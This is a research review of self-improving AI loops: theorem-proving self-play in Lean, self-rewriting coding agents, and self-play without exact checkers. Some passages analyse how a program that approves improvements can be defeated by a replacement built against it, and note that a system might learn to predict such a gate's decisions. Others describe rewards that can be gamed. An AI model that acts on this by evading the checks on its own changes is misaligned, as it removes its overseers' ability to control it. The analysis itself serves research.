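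The ideal update makes every correct answer more likely, so it would not cause such losses. But real training uses a limited sample of answers, and an update that helps on one problem can hurt performance on another. The trained models' final answers also became less varied. Average accuracy for ProRL, a model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the entropy of its final answers fell by about half.

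Most of the tests in these comparisons check only the final answer, whereas Lean checks the whole proof, so a model can't pass by guessing a number. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare false acceptances matter when a model makes thousands of attempts. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Some of the problems that base models appear able to solve may therefore be lucky guesses.

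No finite test can establish that a model is unable to solve a problem. After 8,192 failed attempts, its success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

### Evidence that training extends reach

Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, claimed in 2025 that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do. As Wu and colleagues summarise the argument, earlier studies had concentrated on fields such as mathematics, where base models may already have been trained too heavily. Liu and colleagues reported clear gains, even at large *k*, on logic puzzles that the base model did poorly on.

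Some of those gains are in reliability rather than new ability. On one family of dice puzzles, the base model solved none with four attempts per puzzle, while ProRL solved 82%. But when Wu and colleagues allowed 8,192 attempts, the base model solved every puzzle. ProRL needed only 32 attempts to do the same, which is a large practical gain. On other tasks, they found questions that only ProRL solved.

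Liang and colleagues (2025) built a system that is closer to a conjecture-proving loop. It trains on its own variations of existing problems and, according to Chae and colleagues, improved at large *k* as well as at *k* = 1.

The scores Dong and Ma published for STP in Lean allow a rough test. If training only made it easier to find proofs the base model could already reach, STP's lead over that model should shrink as both make more attempts. On the high-school problems in miniF2F, the lead instead grew from 10.8 percentage points at 128 attempts to 11.7 at 3,200. The lead also grew in the shorter run without the human-written practice sets, from 6.8 points to 7.8. On the college-level problems in ProofNet, the full run's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 2.9.

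The miniF2F result is evidence against the strong form of the claim, but 3,200 attempts may be too few to settle the question. DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning model solved about five percentage points more of the problems with 102,400 attempts than with 3,200, so a good number of the problems a prover can solve may take it tens of thousands of attempts. The extra problems that SGS solved do not settle the question either, because the base model did not get a comparably long search in that comparison.

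Minimo, which started from random weights, is the clearest case of a loop surpassing its base model. A base model already trained on most of human mathematics is much harder to surpass, and there is still little evidence that a loop can extend such a model to mathematics it could not already reach.

### Trees, lines and the supply of theorems

If a prover learns mainly from statements it can already prove occasionally, it needs a steady supply of new theorems just beyond those it knows. Chen and Li work out the conditions under which this supply would last, using their network of theorems, in which any given prover finds neighbouring theorems about equally hard.

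They count a theorem as known if the prover succeeds on it with probability at least *p*, and allow the success rates of neighbouring theorems to differ by at most *p*/2. If *p* is 50%, the prover succeeds on any neighbour of a known theorem at least a quarter of the time. It can therefore find a proof, train on it, and start from the neighbour next, without ever attempting a theorem it has almost no chance of proving.

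Chen and Li's result describes how far the loop can go, assuming that training succeeds in every round. Success means that after each round the prover knows all but a small share ε of the theorems in its training distribution. Because this must hold for whatever theorems the loop produces, however many rounds it runs, Chen and Li are in effect assuming that the model never runs out of capacity.

The answer depends on whether every finite set of theorems has enough lines leaving it for its size. We measure a set's size by adding up the number of lines at each theorem in it. This sum must be at most κ times the number of lines leaving the set, with the same constant κ for every set.

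In an infinite tree where each theorem has three neighbours, a connected set of *n* theorems has 3*n* line ends. The *n* − 1 lines that connect the theorems use 2(*n* − 1) of these ends, which leaves *n* + 2 lines going out of the set. Since 3(*n* + 2) is greater than 3*n*, the condition holds with κ = 3. If the set is disconnected, the same count applies to each piece.

In an endless chain of theorems, each theorem is joined by lines to two neighbours. A stretch of *n* theorems has 2*n* line ends but only two lines going out, so κ must be at least *n*. Since *n* has no upper limit, no single constant works for every stretch. A conjecturer that steps at random along the chain often doubles back, so after 100 steps it is typically about 10 theorems from its starting point, and after 10,000 steps only about 100.

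When the condition holds, the guaranteed number of known theorems grows in each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

For the tree, this is about 12% per round if training is perfect. If the prover fails to learn 5% of its training theorems, the figure drops to 1.2%, and at a failure rate of 1/18 (about 5.6%), the guarantee disappears. So the result is sensitive to small training errors even when the network has an ideal shape.

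We don't know whether mathematics looks more like the tree or the line, because logic alone does not determine the network. Its links depend on how every prover in a class behaves, and one prover that treats two theorems very differently is enough to remove the link between them. Nobody can list the neighbours of even a single theorem with certainty. Testing a large sample would not settle the question either, since the condition covers finite sets of every size.

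Chen and Li's own example of a theorem network is a more borderline case. It uses the discrete logarithm problem, which asks for the exponent that produces a given number. For instance, 2⁷ leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23, so the answer for 13 is 7. Doubling 13 and taking the remainder again gives 3, so the answer for 3, the neighbouring problem, is 8. A prover that can solve either problem can easily solve the other. Each problem has just two such neighbours, and all the problems together form a closed ring.

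The number of theorems could grow exponentially without any advance in mathematics, because a conjecturer can make new theorems from any existing one by adding "and 7 + 5 = 12" or another easy fact. The new statements will be about as hard for most provers as the original. Counting theorems is also misleading because one Lean command can prove any sum of two specific whole numbers. Apart from limits on memory, a prover that has learned this command can already prove infinitely many theorems.

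Chen and Li's diversity-seeking conjecturer partly addresses this by moving to other areas sooner. Suppose theorems form clusters of 1,000, with each theorem linked to every other theorem in its cluster and to one theorem in each of three other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster about 0.3% of the time, while their conjecturer leaves about three quarters of the time. They prove this advantage only for very regular networks of this kind. Reaching another cluster gives breadth rather than depth, and they acknowledge that their framework does not readily capture combining two known results into a third, such as deriving "*X* implies *Z*" from "*X* implies *Y*" and "*Y* implies *Z*".

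### Can a loop invent useful concepts?

Mathematicians often reach deeper results by introducing a new definition. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that current AI systems mostly search with concepts people have given them. It calls their difficulty in inventing new concepts the vocabulary gap. STP and SGS fit this description because their conjecturers write new statements using definitions from Lean's existing library, and neither loop rewards inventing new definitions.

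Definitions can make proofs much shorter, but they don't let Lean prove any statement in the old vocabulary that was unprovable before, because one can always replace a new word with its meaning. Suppose the first of ten definitions uses some expression twice, and each later definition uses the previous one twice. Writing out the last in full then takes 1,024 copies of the expression. A proof that fits on a page with the definitions could be far too long to find without them.

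Cao and Yang's test for a useful concept reflects this. Take a family of problems and a fixed search budget. A new concept must meet two conditions:

- Compression: the length of the definition plus the total length of the solutions that use it is less than the total length of the solutions without it.
- Feasibility: at least some problems that had no solution within the budget now have one.

For example, a definition that takes 50 symbols and shortens 20 proofs by 5 symbols each saves 50 symbols overall, but it still fails the test if it makes no new problem solvable. Cao and Yang give unsolved problems an infinite length, so to make the compression condition meaningful, we should apply it only to problems that are solvable both with and without the concept.

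The library that Ota and colleagues' system built for itself comes close to passing, because it let the system reach new results within its search limit. But its entries were theorems about the logical symbols the system began with, and none introduced a new kind of object. DreamCoder, an earlier program-writing system, went a little further. It turned code fragments that recurred in its solutions into named functions and used those to solve more tasks. Cao and Yang accept this as a limited form of concept invention, because people supplied the tasks and the means of marking them.

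A conjecture-proving loop could do something similar. Lean can confirm that a definition is well formed, and a program can measure how much it shortens existing proofs. Deciding which definitions to keep is harder, a difficulty that Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. A concept may be useful only for problems that nobody can state until the concept exists. A loop that keeps only definitions that shorten existing proofs will discard such concepts, but if it keeps every definition, the prover has to search through a growing number of useless ones.

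Cao and Yang also claim that no current system could invent the concept of number after seeing only scenes with different quantities of objects, but they report no experiment on this. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested a much smaller step. Its small language models learned single-digit arithmetic with positive numbers, then failed on sums involving zero, whether or not they had first trained on ordinary text. The models coped when the researchers withheld another digit instead. This suggests that extending a concept to a new kind of case is harder than filling a gap among familiar ones. But the models had no checker to learn from and could not practise on tasks of their own, so the result is weak evidence about what a loop could do.

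A fixed vocabulary does not by itself prevent a loop from being open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing theorems that are both novel and learnable. Elementary arithmetic alone contains endless hard questions, and no program can decide all of them. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a conjecturer could state it without new concepts. But the known proof depends on concepts that mathematicians developed centuries after Fermat. A loop that cannot build such concepts might state deep theorems but never prove them.

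Researchers could apply Hughes and colleagues' test for open-endedness by training a separate model on a loop's theorems up to some round and measuring how well it predicts later ones. Minimo's repeated rewritings of *e* = *e* and the long "or" statements from SGS without its Guide would probably stop counting as novel once the model had learned the pattern. Ota and colleagues' library has a better claim to learnability because its later theorems build on earlier ones, but six generations are too few to show whether the novelty would last.

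## Is any of these loops recursive?

A loop can keep finding new theorems without getting any better at finding them. Recursive self-improvement requires the loop to improve its training method as well as its ability to prove theorems. In a conjecture-proving loop, the training method is how the loop chooses problems, rewards the models and updates their weights. Whether the loop is recursive depends on how much of this method it can change.

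### What the loops change and what people supply

The table breaks three of the loops into parts. Training changes only the weights in the first row, and people supply the rest or leave it fixed.

| Part | Minimo | STP (Lean run) | SGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training changes | Weights of one model in both roles | Weights of one model in both roles | Weights of a prover and a separate conjecturer |
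| Starting model | Random weights | A DeepSeek model trained to write Lean proofs | A later DeepSeek prover |
| Mathematics supplied | Axioms of one field | Proof libraries, LeanWorkbook and practice problems | 3,323 target problems |
| Rule for good conjectures | Hardest 10% of those proved | Pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4 | Difficulty score times Guide score |
| Filters | A program that blocks malformed statements | Elegance filter and reweighting | Frozen Guide, and other models that screened the targets |
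| Learning algorithm | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

People did much of the work of correcting SGS, even though its prover, conjecturer and Guide all start as copies of one model. They revised the Guide's prompt by hand during a long test run. The Guide at first wrote its scores in the right format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the share above 99%. The conjecturer at first produced a usable format only 51.5% of the time, but the loop's own training raised that figure without outside examples. The loop could not correct the Guide in the same way because the Guide is frozen.

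Other models, including GPT-5 mini and STP's prover, also screened the target problems. People handled the smaller faults too. When the prover kept getting stuck in infinite loops with Lean's `try` command, Bailey and colleagues stopped rewarding proofs that used it. They also compared four learning rates for each of three training methods before settling on one.

STP's prover therefore contributed to the design of SGS, so the product of one loop helped build the next. This fits the broad form of Good's idea, in which people and machines improve the technology together. But the prover's part was small, because people devised the changes that made SGS better than STP, such as starting from unsolved targets and adding a Guide.

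This is typical of research on self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers and concluded that nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. They contrast this with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Ruling out any fixed external anchor seems too strict, because a loop that rewrote its own learning algorithm could be recursive even if Lean still checked every proof.

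### Does each gain get cheaper?

We can test for recursion by recording how much compute a loop needs for each of a series of equal gains. If the loop is getting better at improving itself, each gain should take less compute than the one before.

The published curves fail this test because they flatten. In *CompassPlay*, the loop with the corrected gradient reward solved 2,010 targets in its first 93 rounds and only 21 more in the next 57. The base model could probably have solved many of the 2,010 without further training, so the comparison exaggerates the slowdown, but the later gains clearly did not take less training. Minimo's progress also slowed in its last rounds.

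The curve fitted to SGS adds little evidence, because its formula implies that once a loop is halfway to its asymptote, each further gain of the same size takes more compute than the last. If B = 1, for example, going from 80% to 90% of the way takes three times as much compute as going from 70% to 80%. The measured solve rates flatten regardless of the formula.

The loops could still be recursive despite the measured flattening, because the remaining problems are harder. Suppose training makes the conjecturer twice as good at writing useful exercises, while the unsolved targets are four times as hard as the earlier ones. Each new solution then takes twice as much work, even though the loop has become better at improving itself. So we can't tell from the curves whether these loops became better at learning, only that they did not speed up on a fixed list of problems.

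The learning algorithm also stayed the same throughout every run, so the curves show how far one algorithm can go. A loop that could revise its own reward might get past the plateau that SGS reaches, or it might plateau sooner by making the reward easier to earn. These curves don't show which is more likely.

### A better conjecturer as a better teacher

One could reply that the loops are already partly recursive. The conjecturer supplies the prover's training data, so training the conjecturer improves the process that improves the prover. SGS solved fewer targets when Bailey and colleagues froze the conjecturer, which is some evidence that training the conjecturer made the prover's later training more productive.

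But this may only mean that the conjecturer kept up with the prover, while the frozen conjecturer's exercises became too easy. A teacher who sets harder exercises as the class advances isn't necessarily becoming a better teacher. In SGS, the benefit also goes mainly from the conjecturer to the prover. The two have separate weights, so a prover that learns more mathematics does not directly make the conjecturer better at writing exercises. In STP and Minimo, one model fills both roles, so knowledge gained from proving could improve its conjectures.

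A fairly simple experiment could test whether the conjecturer gets better at training provers or only keeps pace with the prover it trains. Researchers would save the conjecturer from an early round and a late one, then use each to train a copy of the same prover on new target problems, with equal compute. If the prover trained by the late conjecturer solved more, the loop would have made the conjecturer better at training that prover. Repeating this with weak and strong provers would show whether the late conjecturer was better in general or only for strong provers. Bailey and colleagues' frozen-conjecturer run comes close, but it uses the same targets throughout and compares a fixed conjecturer with one that keeps adapting.

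Among the mathematical systems, Ota and colleagues' growing library is perhaps the strongest candidate for partial recursion, because an early discovery can directly make a later one easier. But people wrote the rule for choosing which theorems to keep, and a larger library also gives each search more options to consider.

### Systems that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system with no such fixed parts in *Goedel Machines*, first published in 2003. His later overview of the field, *2006* (2007), explains that a Gödel machine begins with axioms describing its own hardware and software, whatever is known about its environment, and a measure of success that the user chooses. Its proof searcher then generates pairs, each with a program and a proof. When it finds a proof that using the program to rewrite the machine would increase success, the machine carries out the rewrite.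 It can replace any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher.

The difficulty is finding such proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that for real AI systems it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help a programming agent that uses one language model and confuse an agent that uses another. Their system replaces the proof with an experiment. It begins with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. Each round works as follows:

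1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent's test logs are used to propose a new feature, and the agent adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The system keeps weaker agents because some lead to better ones later. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

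After 80 rounds, the best agents were much better than the original. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench, which tests changes to Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Test | Language model | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
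| Polyglot, 50 tasks | o3-mini | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |

The SWE-bench run used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gains with the other two models show that the new code was useful more generally. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the sampling error for a score of 38% is about seven percentage points, and the highest-scoring of many agents probably got lucky. That may be why the best agent's score fell to 30.7% on the full test while the original agent's hardly changed.

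The most relevant comparison for recursion is with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its early gains soon tapered off, and the full system overtook it. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. But the archive, the rule for picking agents and the language model, which supplies most of the ability, all stayed fixed. The system could in principle rewrite a training script for its language model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for later because of the cost. Even without this training, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

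*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds a theoretical limit. If the language model and the tests are fixed, one unchanging program could simulate the whole process, including every change to the code. Rewriting its own code therefore cannot let a system compute anything that was impossible in principle before. It can reduce the time and compute needed, which is what the test for recursion measures.

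Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, came closer to measuring recursion directly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure that people wrote decides what an agent should change. Their version makes this procedure part of the agent's own code, in a component called the meta agent, so the system can rewrite it. To measure a meta agent's skill, they freeze it and let it produce up to *k* new agents for a task:

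improvement@*k* = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of the starting agent)

The system first worked on predicting which research papers conferences would accept and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. It was then tested on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 new agents, the original meta agent had a median improvement of zero. The meta agent from the earlier tasks reached 0.62, even when it started from the same untrained task-solving code. Transferring only the task-solving code gave 0.10. The system had written itself tools for tracking scores and keeping notes on past changes, which probably helped on the new task.

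This is better evidence of improvement at improving than any of the mathematical loops provides. However, the starting agent scored zero because it did not write its answers in the required format, and fixing the format may account for much of the gain. The advantage also largely disappeared in a longer test. When the system could rewrite itself for 200 rounds, it scored 0.64 with the earlier experience and 0.61 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking agents all stayed fixed.

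Other successors address the possibility that an agent good at programming may not be good at improving itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the combined performance of its descendants, because its designers found that an agent's test score can differ from its potential for further improvement. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task to separate inherited flaws from accidents of a particular task.

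### Checking a theorem and checking an improvement

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program can decide in general whether a change to an AI system is an improvement, even though a proof checker can decide whether a proof is valid. They call a program that judges such changes a gate. An ideal gate would always reach a verdict, accept every improvement and reject everything else.

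Their proof uses a very simple measure of success, in which a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an ideal gate exists, and the current program outputs 0. Someone could then write a replacement that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If the gate accepts the replacement, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
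- If the gate rejects the replacement, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Moser and colleagues show that the gate is still wrong if it only has to pick one improvement from a list instead of judging every change, or if it can make random choices with a limited error rate. They acknowledge that the techniques are classical and that the result for single changes is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. They also provide a version of their main theorems in Lean.

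But mathematics has the same limit. No program can decide which mathematical statements are true, but a proof checker only has to check the finitely many steps of a proof it is given. A Gödel machine likewise accepts a change only if it has a proof that the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues point out that such a test never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but always misses infinitely many good ones.

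In practice, this incompleteness hinders proof-based self-improvement more than it hinders a conjecture-proving loop. The loop can drop a statement it fails to prove and try another, because provable exercises are plentiful. Useful changes to an AI system rarely come with a proof. To prove that a new reward formula will make a prover better at unfamiliar mathematics, someone would first have to describe the network, its training and that mathematics precisely enough to reason about them. None of the three mathematical loops attempts such a proof. Lean checks each proof before it enters the training data, but not whether the resulting update makes the prover better.

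We should not read too much into the impossibility theorem, because its assumptions are demanding. It shows that every gate fails on some change, but not how common such changes are. The proof constructs a change specifically to defeat a given gate, and a gate that failed only on such changes might still be very useful. Hiding the gate's code would make these changes harder to construct, although a system could learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones.

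The theorem also covers programs that can run forever, whereas SGS limits each output to 8,192 tokens, so its prover always stops. In principle, one could calculate the prover's exact chance of solving a given problem by going through every possible output, but there are far too many to do so in practice. Finally, the theorem covers measures that depend only on what a program computes. On such a measure, a change that gives the same answers with less compute is not an improvement, even though it could let the system reach its next gain with less compute.

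Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be reliable if programs have time limits and the list of proposed changes is finite. The gate runs the current program and each candidate for the permitted number of steps, then returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. The self-defeating replacement no longer works because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, which is too short.

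But this guarantee applies only to the score within the time limit. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly, so its measured score is zero. An update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The measured score rises to one, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time falls to nine. After five such updates, the measured score is five, and the agent can solve only five tasks even with unlimited time. The gate correctly approved every update because each one raised the measured score. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

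A cumulative solve rate can also hide losses, because it can't fall even if the current prover can no longer solve some of the problems counted. Bailey and colleagues therefore also tracked the share of targets the prover could solve in eight fresh attempts. This share rose steadily, which is good evidence that SGS was improving overall, although the prover could still have lost the ability to solve some individual targets.

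## What happens when the same loop runs without an exact checker?

In most subjects, no program can confirm that an answer is right, so a loop that sets its own tasks has to estimate which of its answers are correct and train on those estimates. Researchers have mostly studied this with mathematics questions that are written in ordinary language and have a short final answer. This lets them withhold the correct answers during training and still test the model afterwards on problems with known answers.

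### Letting the answers vote

A common substitute for a checker is a majority vote. The solver answers the same question several times, and the loop treats the most frequent answer as correct. This works when the solver is right more often than it makes any single mistake. Suppose it gives the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. With 10 attempts, the right answer wins the vote 63% of the time and ties 20% of the time. With 100 attempts, it wins 97% of the time. If the solver makes many different mistakes, the right answer can win with a much smaller share of the attempts.

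But if the shared mistake is the more common answer, extra votes make the wrong label more certain. For example, suppose a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, because it spends twice as long at the lower speed, but averaging the two speeds gives 45. If six of a solver's ten attempts give 45, the loop will reward those six and penalise the four correct ones. On that question, Rad and colleagues' *J* is negative, so training makes the mistake more common.

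A vote would also discard a rare success as an outlier. With Lean, even if only one proof attempt in 19,000 succeeds, that proof is accepted and the prover can learn from it.

### R-Zero's labels get worse as its questions get harder

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop around such votes. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver. The solver answers each new question ten times. If *p* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer's reward is

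reward = 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0.2 when nine do. After training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the loop keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. The solver then trains on them, with the most common answer as the label.

This rule is similar to the pass-rate limits in the conjecture-proving loops, but here it makes the labels less reliable. The proposer is rewarded most for questions that split the solver's answers, and a split vote is weak evidence of the correct answer.

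Huang and colleagues checked the labels against stronger models' answers, which they assumed were correct. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training. The last two columns are from a version in which one model filled both roles.

| Round | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Score | Labels correct, one model (Gemini) | Score, one model |
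|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 | 63% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 | 47% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 | 33% | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42% | 46.5 | 34% | 43.9 |

The score rose for three rounds, even though Gemini marked about half of the third round's labels as wrong. It fell in the fourth round but stayed above its starting value. When the researchers left the proposer untrained, the solver still reached 45.0, so more than a third of the gain did not depend on training the proposer.

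The version that used one model for both roles peaked after a single round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. STP and Minimo also use one model for both roles, but the model's confidence doesn't affect the checker's verdict.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked in the third, when 49% were correct. Since no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline, they suspect a form of model collapse. This argument isn't decisive, because larger models may tolerate more wrong labels. A direct test would repeat the fourth round with the same questions and correct answers. If the score still fell, wrong labels could not be the cause.

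A second control, with random labels, would show how much of the early gain depended on the labels at all.

### OpenSIR avoids the hardest questions

R-Zero started from base models with little further training. *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) tested R-Zero on models already trained extensively to follow instructions or reason, and found that it helped little or did harm. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests, including scores for the paper's own loop, also called OpenSIR. The "human problems" column shows scores after ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,473 school problems with answers.

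| Starting model | Before | Human problems | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.6 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.9 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 76.2 |

OpenSIR did better than Absolute Zero on all four models, although Absolute Zero checks answers with a code executor and OpenSIR uses only votes. The comparison somewhat favours OpenSIR, because its developers ran all the tests and Absolute Zero trains on programs. Still, an executor evidently does not guarantee a useful loop.

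In OpenSIR, one model both writes and solves the questions, starting from "What is 1+1?". OpenSIR's main addition is a reward for questions that are far in meaning from every earlier question, as measured by a separate language model. Without this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 26.8 instead of 29.6, and its questions covered 3,328 mathematical concepts instead of 5,914.

OpenSIR normally keeps questions on which between 50% and 90% of the answers agree. GPT-5 agreed with 71% of the resulting labels. When Kwan and colleagues lowered the minimum from 50% to 10%, the questions became harder, but GPT-5 agreed with only 42% of the labels, and the model's score fell to 26.0, losing nearly all of the gain. STP, by contrast, trains its conjecturer only on statements that the prover proves in at most a quarter of its attempts. An exact checker therefore lets a loop use hard problems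 that a voting loop has to avoid.

Low agreement can come from a flawed question or from the solver's errors, and a vote cannot separate the two. One early question asked for the lowest ordinary ticket price at which a group would pay no more for VIP tickets, but never gave the VIP price. Only a quarter of the solver's answers agreed. Another question, about a company that hires 10% more people each quarter, was sound, but only one in eight answers agreed because the model was bad at calculating powers. A voting loop has to discard both questions or accept both. In Lean, one accepted proof would show that a hard statement was worth keeping.

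The main runs lasted 200 steps. In a single longer run, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.6 to 33.5 by step 300, then stayed around 33 until the run ended at step 500. By step 300, the questions had narrowed in topic and difficulty. This plateau resembles the stalls in formal mathematics more than R-Zero's decline.

The gains also went beyond reliability, at least within the range tested. On five hard test sets, OpenSIR solved more problems than the two instruction-following models it started from with any number of attempts tested from 8 to 256, and its lead did not shrink as the number of attempts grew.

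### Training the judge as well

Voting does not help with essays or advice, because two good answers need not match. A loop can instead use a learned judge, a model that scores each answer. If the judge never changes, the solver can learn only the distinctions the judge already makes. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to remove this limit by training the judge along with the proposer and the solver.

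The difficulty is finding correct examples for the judge without asking people, or the judge itself, which answer is better. Chu and colleagues use two kinds of pair whose order they take as given:

- The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the question counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

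Write *J*(*y*) for the judge's score for answer *y*. The judge trains to reduce

loss = −log σ(*J*(better) − *J*(worse)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the judge scores the supposedly better answer two points above the other answer, the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer two points below, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the judge much more.

J-Zero outscored the loops it was compared with by an average of 4.2 points on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other loops, including R-Zero, declined after two. Chu and colleagues attribute the longer improvement mainly to training the judge, since a frozen judge gave weaker results.

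This is the best evidence so far that a loop without a checker can last. The results on the eleven checkable sets are stronger evidence than those on the other three, where any score depends on a person's or a model's opinion of quality. Despite the "zero data" in the paper's full title, the judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to score answers.

The method's weak point is its assumption about which answer in each pair is better. The solver and proposer start as the same model, so their answers may differ little in quality at first. An assembled answer may also be longer without being more accurate, in which case the judge could learn to prefer length. The proposer's reward also has a flaw that conjecture-proving loops avoid. It is highest when the solver's answers score worst, so an impossible question can earn the maximum reward. Chu and colleagues limit the harm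 by training the solver on the questions whose answers differ most in score, which excludes questions that always get bad answers.

### Anchoring the loop in outside material

Another way to steady a loop is to mix in material the model did not write, most simply human-labelled problems. When Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero first and then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on labelled problems, it scored 2.35 points higher than when trained on the labelled problems alone. Mixing both kinds of data from the start helped less, adding about half a point on the mathematics tests.

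Kwan and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Training on half GSM8K and half OpenSIR questions in every step gave an average score of 31.4, compared with 30.6 when GSM8K came first, 29.6 for OpenSIR alone and 28.3 for GSM8K alone. Human data thus adds one or two points, and the best way to combine it with self-generated data is unclear. These comparisons use final scores, so they don't show whether human data would have delayed R-Zero's decline or OpenSIR's plateau, which would be a more valuable benefit.

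A proposer can also take labels from documents by writing questions from passages that state the answers. Mistakes that the solver repeats across attempts then don't affect the labels, but a label can still be wrong if the passage is wrong or the proposer misreads it. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to search agents, which look up information before they answer. It reports that agents trained without any human-written question-and-answer data match or beat strong agents trained with human supervision.

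Outside material can also supply new tasks. Pu and colleagues found that their programming loop stagnated even with a strict filter and accurate marking. Late in a run with that filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were both valid and suitably difficult for the solver. They suggest adding outside tasks at intervals. The drawback, as Chu and colleagues point out, is that outside material ties what the loop can learn to what people chose.

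### Does a better signal mean more improvement?

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank the signals a loop can use from strongest to weakest: formal checkers, execution tests, learned judges, and a model's own assessment of itself. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with stronger signals. They offer this as a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

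The pattern could have other causes. Fields with good checkers also have more practice problems and more researchers, and their results are easier to publish. To test the ranking, researchers would need to keep the base model, tasks and compute the same and change only the signal. Formal mathematics is a good place to do this. Researchers could run the same loop four times, marking attempts with Lean in the first run, a test of selected cases in the second, a learned judge in the third and the prover's own confidence in the fourth. They would then use Lean to measure all four provers. The runs would have to be long, because R-Zero seemed to be working well for three rounds.

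Pu and colleagues ran a small version of this test, and their results do not fit a simple ranking. Once an executor had removed the bad tasks, marking answers by agreement worked almost as well as marking them against the true output. The ranking may therefore matter more for choosing which tasks to train on than for marking answers.

More evidence supports the bottom of the ranking. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They also describe a study of nine models translating literature, in which revision improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original.

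*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tried to measure how such self-criticism loses its effect. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each revised their own answers over ten rounds, on tasks that included arithmetic and code. DeVilling measured how much of the text changed from one version to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. Without outside checks, the average fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, a drop of 55%. When a single fact or calculation was verified in the third round, the amount of change rose again.

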